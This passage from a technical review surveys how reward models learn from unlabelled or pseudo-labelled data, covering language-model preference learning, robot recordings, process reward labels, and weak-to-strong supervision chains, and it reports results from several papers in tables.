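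*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* later ran the same loop as a baseline with far fewer labels, starting from 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback. The table compares the loop with SimPO, a relative of DPO, trained on the labelled pairs alone. The length-corrected win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares a policy's answers with a reference model's.

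| Policy and number of labels | Win rate, labels only | Win rate, self-training | MT-Bench, labels only | MT-Bench, self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 611 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 6,113 | 18.1 | 16.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama3-8B, 611 | 14.3 | 14.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama3-8B, 6,113 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 6.2 |

Self-training raised the win rate in three of the four cases and lowered the MT-Bench score by about 2 points in all of them. This result is not decisive, because researchers tend to tune a rival method less carefully than their own. But it shows that we can't assume the RewardBench gains from 43,750 labels will hold with a few hundred labels, or carry over to the policy.

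### Learning from unlabelled pairs without labelling them

A reward model can also learn from unlabelled pairs without judging them. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model to write both responses in a pair from the prompt alone. The pairs had no preference labels, and the order of the responses carried no meaning. This was meant to teach the model how responses relate to prompts and how two responses to the same prompt can differ. They then trained it on labelled pairs to predict the better response.

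This method is a useful comparison with chains because it uses the same kind of unlabelled data but never trains on a model's verdicts, so there is no risk that the model will learn from its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection and ignored the labels in the first stage. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in both stages scored 85.1 on RewardBench, compared with 80.0 for an ordinary reward model of the same type trained on the same labels. Removing the first stage from the full method lowered the score by 3.9 points.

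The rest of the gain came from label smoothing, which sets the training target for the preferred response at 0.9 instead of 1. For two responses with scores s(A) and s(B), where the label favours A, the loss becomes

loss = −log P(A over B) + 0.1 · (s(A) − s(B))

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalizes separating the scores too far. Without the second term, training would keep pushing the scores apart. With it, the loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.9, or a score difference of about 2.2. In a 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised the RewardBench score from 82.1 to 83.6. Self-training with rounded pseudo-labels has the opposite effect, since it treats a label with a probability of 0.8 as certain.

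Wang and colleagues also adapted their finished model to judge summaries. With 3,000 labelled summary pairs, it reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for a reward model trained on all 92,000. The adapted model had already trained on 400,000 general preference labels, so the ratio of about 30 between the two summary label counts is not a label multiplier. Still, the result suggests that developers with a good general reward model may need few new labels for a related task, whether or not they use a chain.

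### Labelling single responses

Pairs of answers to the same prompt take some effort to produce, but many collections of single answers already exist. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* labels each single answer as good or bad by comparing its score with a threshold. The score is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to the answer, multiplied by a constant, so the policy labels its own training data without a separate reward model.

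To set the threshold, the method estimates how the scores of winning and losing responses in the labelled pairs are distributed, then picks the value that would misclassify the fewest of them. It keeps updating this threshold as training changes the policy. The method uses every response, however uncertain. At the start, all the weight is on the labelled pairs, and it gradually shifts to the pseudo-labelled responses. With 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 single responses, the weight on the labelled pairs can fall to about 3%.

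A theorem supports the use of a threshold. It assumes that extreme scores are rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Let the threshold lie a distance t₁ above the mean score of losing responses and t₂ below the mean score of winning ones, and let σ₁ and σ₂ measure the spread of the two groups. With n labelled pairs, the threshold separates every labelled loser from every labelled winner with probability at least 1 − α if

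n · (e^(−t₁²/(2σ₁²)) + e^(−t₂²/(2σ₂²))) ≤ α

This condition is very demanding. For 611 pairs, equal spreads of 1 and a 95% guarantee, each distance must be about 4.5, so the two means must be about 9 standard deviations apart. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly has means only about 1 standard deviation apart. The theorem therefore applies to a model that already makes no mistakes on its labelled data. Its guarantee also covers only those labelled responses, not the single responses that receive pseudo-labels.

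The experiments support the method better than the theorem does, but they also offer a simpler explanation for most of the gain. The researchers trained some policies to imitate every response, as if all of them were good. The table gives the length-corrected win rates for Mistral-7B.

| Training | 611 labelled pairs | 6,113 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, labelled pairs only | 13.2 | 18.1 |
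| SimPO, plus imitation of all single responses | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO, labelled pairs only | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| DPO, plus imitation of all single responses | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| Threshold pseudo-labels | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SimPO is the closer comparison, because the threshold method uses its loss for the labelled pairs. Sorting the responses into good and bad added 1.6 points to SimPO with imitation at the smaller label budget and 2.7 at the larger. The threshold method beat DPO with imitation by only 0.2 and 0.5 points. Most of the improvement came from having 20,786 well-written answers to copy. In one example from the paper, the policy answers a question about sewing on a button with a list of supplies and numbered steps, much like an answer to a similar question in the unlabelled data.

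A small synthetic experiment in the same paper comes close to the control with shuffled labels suggested in the previous section. The task was to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest, and 1,000 single responses accompanied the labelled pairs. With 10 correctly labelled pairs, accuracy was 84%. When the researchers reversed half of the labels, which removes nearly all the information in them, accuracy was still 76%. With 100 pairs, the same change cut accuracy from 96% to 56%. So with 10 pairs, most of the result did not depend on the labels being right. Ten pairs is too few to show why, but the result is a reason to doubt that a success with very few labels is due to those labels.

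### Calibrating on human labels

Judging single responses is also difficult because scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss fixes only score differences. *PerSPL* gives the example of one prompt with scores of 101 and 100 and another with scores of 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but with any single threshold between 1 and 100, both answers to the first prompt would count as good and both answers to the second as bad.

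The method adds a small penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero without constraining the difference between the pair's two scores. In the example, both pairs would end up with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold at zero would classify all four responses correctly.

*PerSPL* is for reward models that learn the preferences of individual users. For each user, it fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that the user would have chosen the response. It fits this curve only to the user's own comparisons, never to pseudo-labels. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, for example, a response counts as good for that user if the probability is above 0.8 and bad if it is below 0.2, and the method ignores anything in between. The method therefore checks the model's confidence against human choices throughout training, unlike the loop with Llama and Gemma.

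The restart before each round resets only the small part of the model that sits on top of a large, fixed reward model from the developer Skywork. Much of what the system has learned about good responses therefore comes from Skywork's earlier training, and the user's labels mainly adjust how the system weights that information.

The researchers tested the two additions, centring and unlabelled responses, separately and together. The table gives accuracy for users whose comparisons were used in the main training. In HelpSteer2, the response ratings come from people, but the users are simulated and have either similar or more varied tastes. In Reddit TLDR, real people compared summaries, and the model had either 100 or 150 comparisons from each person.

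| Training | HelpSteer2, similar tastes | HelpSteer2, varied tastes | Reddit, 100 labels | Reddit, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Labels and centring | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| Labels and unlabelled responses | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| All three | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

The unlabelled responses raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points when the scores were centred to make them comparable across prompts, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points when they were not. For new users, whose comparisons the model saw only after the main training, the gains were between 0 and 0.6 points, and only one of the four was clearly different from zero.

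These gains are much smaller than Llama's 15 points on RewardBench, probably because the model starts with features from a strong reward model and has less left to learn. Comparing it with a model trained only on the labels is also stricter than comparing it with an untrained model, because both trained models use the same fixed features.

### Which labels to trust

The methods use quite different rules to decide how far a model should rely on its own judgement.

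| Method | What it learns from | How it limits the effect of bad labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* | Pseudo-labels for pairs | Discards those with a probability below 0.8 |
| *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* | Pseudo-labels for single responses | Discards none, but sets the threshold from labelled pairs and increases the weight of pseudo-labels slowly |
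| *PerSPL* | Pseudo-labels for single responses, separately for each user | Calibrates confidence on human labels and ignores uncertain responses |
| Wang and colleagues | Unlabelled pairs | Uses no pseudo-labels |

The confidence threshold made almost no difference in *PerSPL*, although it looks like the central safeguard in the original loop. On HelpSteer2, thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 gave accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. At 0.5 the method keeps practically every pseudo-label, yet accuracy was only 0.19 points lower than at the researchers' chosen setting. A model can therefore learn from nearly all of its own labels without ending up where it started or doing badly.

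That result may not carry over to the larger models. In this test, human comparisons had 70% of the weight in the training loss, and training could change only a small part of the model, so a few bad pseudo-labels could do only limited damage. In Llama's third round, pseudo-labels made up 88% of the training examples, and training could change the whole model. The experiments with Llama and Gemma used only a threshold of 0.8, so they don't show the effect of changing it.

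The source of the unlabelled data had a larger effect than the threshold. *PerSPL* tested this with simulated users, after reversing 20% of their labels to make the task harder. Adding unlabelled responses from the same language models as the labelled ones raised accuracy by 3.21 points over training on the labelled data alone. The gain fell to 2.14 points when half of the unlabelled responses came from two other language models, and to 0.66 points when all of them did.

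Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern without pseudo-labels. They trained a reward model on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, either directly or after training it on 100,000 unlabelled pairs. Its accuracy was 56.5% without the unlabelled pairs, 67.4% when they came from general data with no summaries, 71.6% when the general data included some summaries, and 74.7% when all the unlabelled pairs were summaries.

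## Carrying a learned reward to other datasets and tasks

A reward model that could label data quite unlike its seed data would be especially valuable, because developers often have large stores of old data collected without the current task in mind.

Carrying a learned reward to new data is difficult because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a reward model learned from and the data it later has to judge. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a robot may have to pick up a cup with an unfamiliar shape, but people would still agree on whether it had succeeded. The standard can also change, because a new group of people judges the same answers by different criteria. A perfect reward model would judge new inputs correctly, but accuracy on the old data doesn't help if the standard has changed.

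Researchers have used learned rewards to label recordings of other tasks and to judge harder or different problems. They have also turned coarse labels into finer ones, such as turning a verdict on a solution's final answer into verdicts on each step.

### Relabelling a robot's old recordings

Robot recordings are slow and expensive to make, so researchers have a strong incentive to reuse them. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, collected over 400 hours of a robot arm's activity, including movements steered by people, attempts by trained policies, and random movements. For each new task, people labelled a small share of the recordings and a reward model labelled the rest.

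People gave their labels by reward sketching. An annotator moves through a video and draws a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how close the robot is to completing the task. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. Annotators tended to agree on which moments in a video were better, but not on the overall scale, so the reward model learned mainly from the order. If the sketch puts one frame more than 0.2 above another, the loss for that pair is

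loss = max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

where r is the model's score. With scores of 0.40 for the worse frame and 0.45 for the better one, the loss is 0.05, and it reaches zero once the scores are 0.1 apart. A separate term gives different videos a common scale. It pushes the score above 0.9 for frames that the annotator sketched above 0.85, and below 0.7 for frames sketched lower. *PerSPL* later used centring to solve a similar problem with language models.

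People sketched rewards for 894 episodes of lifting a green block and 1,201 of stacking it on a red one, out of about 37,900 episodes in the dataset of block recordings. For lifting a cloth, they sketched rewards for 585 of about 36,500 episodes. The policies then trained on the stored recordings without controlling the robot. The table shows how often the block policies succeeded on the real robot, with ten starting positions for each condition.

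| Recordings used to train the policy | Lifting, normal | Lifting, hard | Lifting, unseen objects | Stacking, normal | Stacking, hard | Stacking, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| All except random movements | 80% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Target task only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Policies trained without recordings from other tasks almost always failed, even though the target tasks had 8,500 and 10,300 episodes of their own. Most of the recordings from other tasks probably showed no progress on the target task, so the reward model only had to give them low scores. That is easier than ranking two good attempts, and the policy can still learn from these scores which actions don't help.

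The reward model stayed the same in this comparison, so the results measure the value of the extra recordings, not the accuracy of their labels. Cabi and colleagues also didn't train a policy on human labels for the whole store, which leaves the label multiplier unknown.

The transfer to other tasks was also limited. Each task had its own reward model, which only judged progress on that task. The recordings came from the same kind of robot with the same cameras, and people had sketched some episodes from earlier tasks so that the reward model would see a wider range of situations. When early policies behaved badly but received a high reward, which the researchers call "delusions", people sketched those episodes and retrained the model. They usually repeated this two or three times, so the procedure also depended on new human labels.

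### Recordings that may contain successes

Old recordings of the same task present a different problem, because some show success but nobody has marked which ones. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL, which starts from a small set of good demonstrations. In its simplest form, the reward model learns to give 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every unlabelled frame. A model that learned this too well would memorize the demonstrations and reject every other success.

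The main version of ORIL corrects for the hidden successes with positive-unlabelled learning. If a share h of the unlabelled frames are successes, and the model treats every unlabelled frame as a failure, then

loss on unlabelled frames = h · loss on successes + (1 − h) · loss on failures

Training can use the demonstrations to estimate how much of the loss on unlabelled frames comes from successes, and subtract that part. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled frames are successes, the average loss on unlabelled frames is 0.60, and the average loss on demonstration frames treated as failures is 1.80. Successes then account for 0.25 × 1.80 = 0.45 of the 0.60, and the remaining 0.15 comes from real failures.

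The researchers tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated arm, using 8,000 episodes for each. The table compares the policies' average returns, where higher is better. "Fixed labels" means the policy trained directly on the ones and zeros, with no reward model.

| Task | Demonstrations | Best imitation policy | Fixed labels | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put into box | 161 | 180 | 302 | 305 | 325 |
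| Insertion | 189 | 146 | 100 | 260 | 302 |
| Slide | 189 | 181 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 298 | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

The learned reward closed 86% of the gap between the better imitation policy and the true reward on the box task, but only 25% on the slide task. The 86% overstates the reward model's contribution, because fixed labels did almost as well on the box task. The reward model made a much larger difference on the insertion and slide tasks.

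ORIL can in principle use recordings of other tasks, but here the unlabelled episodes came from logs of the same task. In a separate test on four simulated control tasks, Żołna and colleagues doubled each dataset by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's score rose by 10% on one task, stayed about the same on another, and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. The score from imitating all the data fell on every task, by 20% to 37%. The learned reward therefore filtered out some of the bad data, but how well it did so depended on the task.

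### How accurate the reward has to be

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of label on the same four simulated tasks. An episode label marks a whole recording as a success but does not show when it occurred. A timestep label marks each moment as successful or not. The simulator produced both kinds from its true reward, so the labels contained no human error or disagreement.

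For episode labels, the researchers assumed that the early part of a successful recording should have a reward of 0 and the later part 1. They split the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. Each model then labelled the half it had not seen, and the next pair of models trained on those labels, which makes this a chain in the strict sense. The researchers did not round the labels to 0 or 1, but the next models could still learn from them because each label came from a model trained on different recordings.

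Repeating this step hardly changed the best policies but improved the weaker ones, which came from less suitable training settings. This is useful when developers can't easily tell which settings are best, though it is a smaller benefit than improving the best result.

With timestep labels, the reward models started from only 16 to 47 annotated episodes per task. Adding the unlabelled recordings, with every timestep labelled 0, brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward. Training on annotated episodes alone seldom did as well, even with eight times as many. That suggests a label multiplier above 8 on most of the tasks. But the researchers also annotated 59 to 101 validation episodes per task to choose among reward models. If these are counted too, the comparison supports only a multiplier of at least about 2 to 4. The zeros were also assumed rather than predicted by an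 earlier reward model, so much of the benefit may come from giving the model examples of failure.

Konyushkova and colleagues found that reward models with low accuracy scores could still produce good policies, but this depended heavily on how the policy learned. Their main algorithm mostly imitates recorded actions and uses the reward to decide which ones to imitate. They also tried replacing it with D4PG, which depends more directly on the reward. Policies trained with D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward but failed completely with a learned one. Cabi and colleagues succeeded with an algorithm similar to D4PG, but their reward measured gradual progress and people had corrected it several times.

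Later evidence also suggests that accuracy matters. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward's accuracy and the policy's success. A learned reward for gradual progress also worked much better than one for success or failure. Whether an imperfect reward is good enough can therefore depend on the combination of labels and algorithm.

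### Places where nobody can measure the reward

A robot's task may stay the same while its surroundings become more difficult. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* studied this case in simulation by making the true reward available only in some environments. In one task, a robot under 10% of normal gravity had to jump over a wall. The reward was available when the wall was 0.2 metres high, but not when it was 0.5 metres high.

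A simple way to transfer the reward is to fit a model to the known rewards and apply it in the new environments. The method in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* instead trains a policy where the reward is available and treats its attempts there as examples of good behaviour. It then looks for a reward that would explain those attempts, using the formula

P(attempt) = e^R(attempt) / Z

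where R is the total reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attempt with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. The method alternates between adjusting the reward model, so that the earlier attempts become more likely, and training the policy on that reward in the new environments. The reward model therefore learns from the unlabelled environments as well as judging what happens in them.

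The table gives the success rate across a wide range of conditions.

| Task | Policy trained only where the reward is known | Reward model fitted to known rewards | Reward inferred from earlier attempts | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going around an obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Moving a heavier arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jumping a higher wall | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

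On two of the three tasks, fitting a reward model to the known rewards gave worse results than doing no further training. Inaccurate labels in the new environments may not explain this, because even the true reward led to a success rate of only 36% on the obstacle task. The researchers suggest that an inferred reward can make learning easier by giving the policy better guidance along the way. Success rates alone therefore can't show how accurate the transferred labels were.

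These are examples of easy-to-hard generalization, in which supervision on easier cases has to work on harder ones. The correct reward was the same everywhere, which was an important advantage. For example, the robot had to jump differently to clear a higher wall, but the criterion for clearing it didn't change.

### One reward model for many robots

By January 2026, researchers were trying to train a single reward model for many robots and tasks. Lee and colleagues used vision-language models that take a text instruction and a video recording and predict a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

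The researchers drew mainly on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of datasets from many kinds of robot. Nearly all large collections of this type consist of successful demonstrations, which give a reward model little chance to learn about failure. The researchers made new failures from successful videos by changing the instructions. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video becomes a failed attempt when the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". Other models generated these instructions, assigned scores and filtered out doubtful examples. The researchers also cut some videos short to show only partial progress.

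They added recordings from RoboArena, in which people had scored real successes and failures on one type of robot. They trained the final reward models on about 45,000 examples. The table shows the average error of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model on test examples that people had checked. An error of 1 means the score is off by one level on average.

| Training data | Error on all test data | Error on RoboArena |
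|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Human scores from one type of robot did not carry over to the others. A model trained on these scores and successful demonstrations had a larger overall error than the untrained model, probably because it learned to give high scores to almost every video from the other robots. Adding the machine-made failures solved this problem.

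However, they did not improve the results on RoboArena, where the failures occurred naturally. The failures in the rest of the test data came from the same methods as those in the training data, although people had checked the labels. Part of the overall improvement may therefore come from the model's familiarity with this kind of artificial failure. The test instructions were new, but most of the robots were not, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the model would judge an unfamiliar robot.

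The larger, 8-billion-parameter model had an overall error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models compared and just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. But its error reached 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo. The general-purpose models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

A test on a real robot arm gives stronger evidence that the labels are useful. The researchers trained policies on two tasks in scenes the reward model had not seen, and ran 20 trials for each result.

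| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward recovered 64% of the gap to human rewards on the first task and 88% on the second, with no further human labels. Twenty trials is a small sample, and both tasks were short. Lee and colleagues leave longer, multi-stage tasks to future work.

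### Labelling preferences with simple rules

For language models, the transferred labels can come from something much simpler than a reward model. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) wrote rules based on features such as length, reading difficulty, vocabulary and sentiment. Each rule picks one of two responses or abstains. A statistical model, calibrated on a small set of labelled pairs, combines the rules' outputs into a probability. The researchers then trained a reward model on the labelled pairs and the pairs whose rule-based labels had the highest confidence.

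On HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers, the rules' combined label matched the human choice on 53.0% of the pairs they labelled, little better than guessing. The table shows the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of the resulting reward models. The last column gives an estimate of how many human labels ordinary training would need to reach the same score, based on interpolating between the researchers' own results.

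| Human labels | F1, human labels only | Best F1 with rule-made labels | Estimated human labels for the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 3,200 |
| 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 | 4,100 |
| 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain | 7,236 |
| 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain | 14,472 |

The rules thus replaced about 1,800 human labels at the smallest budget and 1,200 at the next, giving label multipliers of about 2.2 and 1.4. Even these figures are generous, because the researchers tried many amounts of rule-made data and reported the best score on the test set. Gains of less than one point could partly come from that choice.

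The results were better on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had supplied the original labels. On one version of the dataset, the rules matched GPT-4's labels on 64.5% of pairs, and adding 323 rule-made labels to 2,863 original ones raised the F1 score from 69.0 to 71.0. Hauptvogel and colleagues suggest that simple rules capture a model's judgement better than they capture human judgement. If so, experiments that use a language model in place of people may overstate how far a small set of human labels can be extended.

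The researchers also tried moving labels to a new dataset. They calibrated the rules on a small set of human judgements called MT-Bench and applied them to about 24,000 new pairs of answers, with prompts from other datasets. Adding 16,522 of these pairs raised the reward model's F1 score on MT-Bench from 71.2 to 78.2. This is the largest gain in the paper, but the test set had only 386 examples and the scores varied considerably between runs. Humans preferred the longer answer in about 70% of the MT-Bench pairs that the length rule labelled. The reward model may have improved partly by relying more on length, which would be a poor guide for people who prefer short answers.

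A rule can also favour the preferred answers on one dataset and the rejected answers on another. Words from a list of harmful terms appeared more often in the rejected answers in the HH-RLHF sample (779 times, against 616 in the preferred answers), but more often in the preferred answers in the UltraFeedback sample (317 times, against 238 in the rejected answers). A rule against these words would therefore tend to help on the first dataset and mislead on the second. Anyone applying a rule to new data needs to know that it still predicts what people want there.

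### From final answers to single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. Step scores can show where a long calculation went wrong, but labelling every step takes people much longer than checking a final answer. Researchers therefore try to infer step labels from answers they already know to be correct.

The usual method is Monte Carlo estimation. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program checks how many attempts reach the right answer. With K attempts, the label can be

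soft label = number of correct attempts / K

or a hard label of 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 if none does. If two of eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these labels partly measure the ability of the model that completes the solution. A strong model may correct an earlier mistake, so the wrong step receives a good label. A model may also make a mistake after a correct step, so the correct step receives a bad label.

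More attempts from each step would give fewer correct steps a hard label of 0, but more wrong steps a hard label of 1. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recovering from a wrong step. With eight independent attempts, it will recover at least once about 83% of the time, and the wrong step will be labelled 1. If the model has only a 10% chance of finishing a difficult problem from a correct step, all eight attempts will fail about 43% of the time, and the correct step will be labelled 0.

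To reduce the first kind, the researchers had another language model check whether each successful attempt had explicitly corrected the step in question. If it had, the attempt no longer counted as evidence that the step was right. They compared the resulting labels with PRM800K, a dataset of individual steps labelled by people. For solutions from one 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with the human labels rose from 66.5% to 69.3%, and the F1 score rose from 0.671 to 0.729.

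They then trained a process reward model on the corrected labels. If its score differed from a label by more than a threshold, the score replaced the label. Suppose a correct step has a label of 0 but the model scores it 0.85. With a threshold of 0.3, the new label is 0.85. They retrained the model on the revised labels and repeated the process with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1. Unlike self-training with a confidence threshold, which filters new labels, this method replaces existing ones.

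Xie and colleagues justify the revisions by arguing that few labels are still wrong after the first correction, so strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. Their own comparison with PRM800K makes this doubtful, since about 31% of the corrected labels still differed from the human ones. The revisions improved the results anyway, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were irregular enough for the model to average out.

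The researchers trained the models on about 128,000 solutions and tested them on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds errors in mathematical solutions. Its F1 score balances finding the errors in wrong solutions against accepting correct ones. Most of the training problems came from the same families as two of ProcessBench's four parts, GSM8K and MATH. The other two, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, contain harder competition problems.

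| Source of the step scores | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original labels | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| Trained after the first correction | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Trained with repeated revisions | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from finding more errors. The model trained on the original labels found the error in 33.2% of wrong solutions, compared with 65.5% after the revisions. Both models accepted more than 90% of correct solutions. One wrong solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The model trained on the original labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model scored it 35.8.

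The corrections also helped on harder problems, but the final model, which was about as good as GPT-4o on GSM8K and MATH, trailed it by 7 points on OlympiadBench and 11 on Omni-MATH. Step labels stay useful on harder problems only if the model that completes the solutions is good enough to finish them from a correct step and does not repair earlier mistakes, which would hide them.

Better step scores had a smaller effect on the choice of final answers. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter language model write eight solutions to each problem and used the process reward model to choose one. Average accuracy across four test sets was 71.5% with the reward model trained on the original labels and 75.9% with the final one. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%. With a 3-billion-parameter language model, the most common answer was correct slightly more often than the reward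 model's choice (66.3% compared with 65.4%).

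## Chains in which each model is more capable than the last

In most of the experiments so far, people could have judged the outputs themselves, and the reward model only saved them time. But some outputs are too difficult for people to judge. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, a person can't reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Researchers have proposed two ways to handle such tasks with a series of increasingly capable models.

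There are two ways to build such a chain. In the first, people label data for a small model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on. In the second, called recursive reward modelling, each trained model helps a person judge the outputs of the next.

### A small model in place of a person

Researchers can't easily test how people would supervise a model more capable than themselves. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* therefore uses a small language model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the more capable model.

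OpenAI's researchers trained a small model, the teacher, on true labels, then used it to label new examples for training a larger model, the student. They compared the student with a ceiling, a model of the same size trained on true labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest.

The researchers tried this on 22 language classification tasks, on chess puzzles in which the model must find the best move, and on the private preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. They also tested bootstrapping, or passing the labels through models of intermediate size. For chess they used two intermediate sizes, so each chain had three links.

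| Task | Gap recovered without bootstrapping | As the difference in size grows | Effect of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0% to over 40% | Falls | Clear improvement, mainly for larger students |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Stays roughly constant | No improvement |

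Reward modelling had the weakest results. Students usually outperformed their teachers, but they closed only about a tenth of the gap, and intermediate models didn't help. The researchers describe their bootstrapping tests outside chess as preliminary. They conclude that the idea is worth pursuing, but naive bootstrapping alone won't be enough to align models much more capable than their supervisors.

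They explain the difference by saying that chess students recovered a good share of a small gap but very little of a large one, so several small steps worked better than one big step. The other tasks did not show this pattern. An invented example shows how much of the difference this can explain. Suppose the teacher scores 50%, and three larger models would score 60%, 70% and 80% if they trained on true labels. The table compares training the largest model directly on the teacher's labels with passing the labels through the other two first.

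| Gap recovered in each small step | Gap recovered in one large step | Score with one large step | Score with three small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 53.0% | 68.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 53.0% | 55.6% |

When small steps recover much more than large ones, as in chess, the chain easily outperforms a single large step. When both recover 10%, as in reward modelling, the chain should still gain 2.6 points. OpenAI's researchers saw no such gain. The difference may have been too small to detect, or a student trained on weak labels may be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests, because it has learned some of the first model's mistakes.

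### Why reward models learned so little

There is direct evidence that students copied their teachers' mistakes. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on human preferences rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. With unlimited data, a student that only fits its teacher's labels would copy the teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap.

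Stopping at the best moment would have raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points. The researchers don't count this as a valid method, because finding that moment requires true labels, which nobody would have for superhuman tasks. But developers who only want to use fewer human labels can set aside a few hundred to decide when to stop.

Training on unlabelled text helped more. Before the student learned from weak labels, the researchers trained it to write both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, without telling it which were which. This raised the share of the gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Together with ideal stopping, it brought the total to between 30% and 40%. Wang and colleagues later used a similar first stage in *GRAM*.

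The most effective change for the language tasks was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Two features of the experiment may make these results too optimistic about human supervision. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, possibly because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to reproduce. But a model that has read a lot of human writing may find human mistakes much easier to predict. The pretraining text also probably contained people discussing tasks like those in the tests, and it would contain no such discussions of superhuman tasks.

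The design also doesn't yield a label multiplier, because it doesn't include the large model trained directly on the small one's true labels.

### Newer reward models and unfamiliar data

The May 2026 experiments in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tested a single link with public models and datasets. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters taught one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion taught one with 8 billion. Each teacher trained on the original labels for half of a dataset, then relabelled the other half for its student.

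With the Llama models, ordinary training on the teacher's labels recovered between 32% and 146% of the gap across six datasets. The 2023 figure was 10%, but the differences in accuracy are more informative than these percentages, because the gap was only about 2 to 5 points of accuracy and a small gap makes the ratio unstable. One Qwen result reached 1,537%.

The researchers also tested a method called ANCHOR, which discourages the student from losing what it learned in pretraining:

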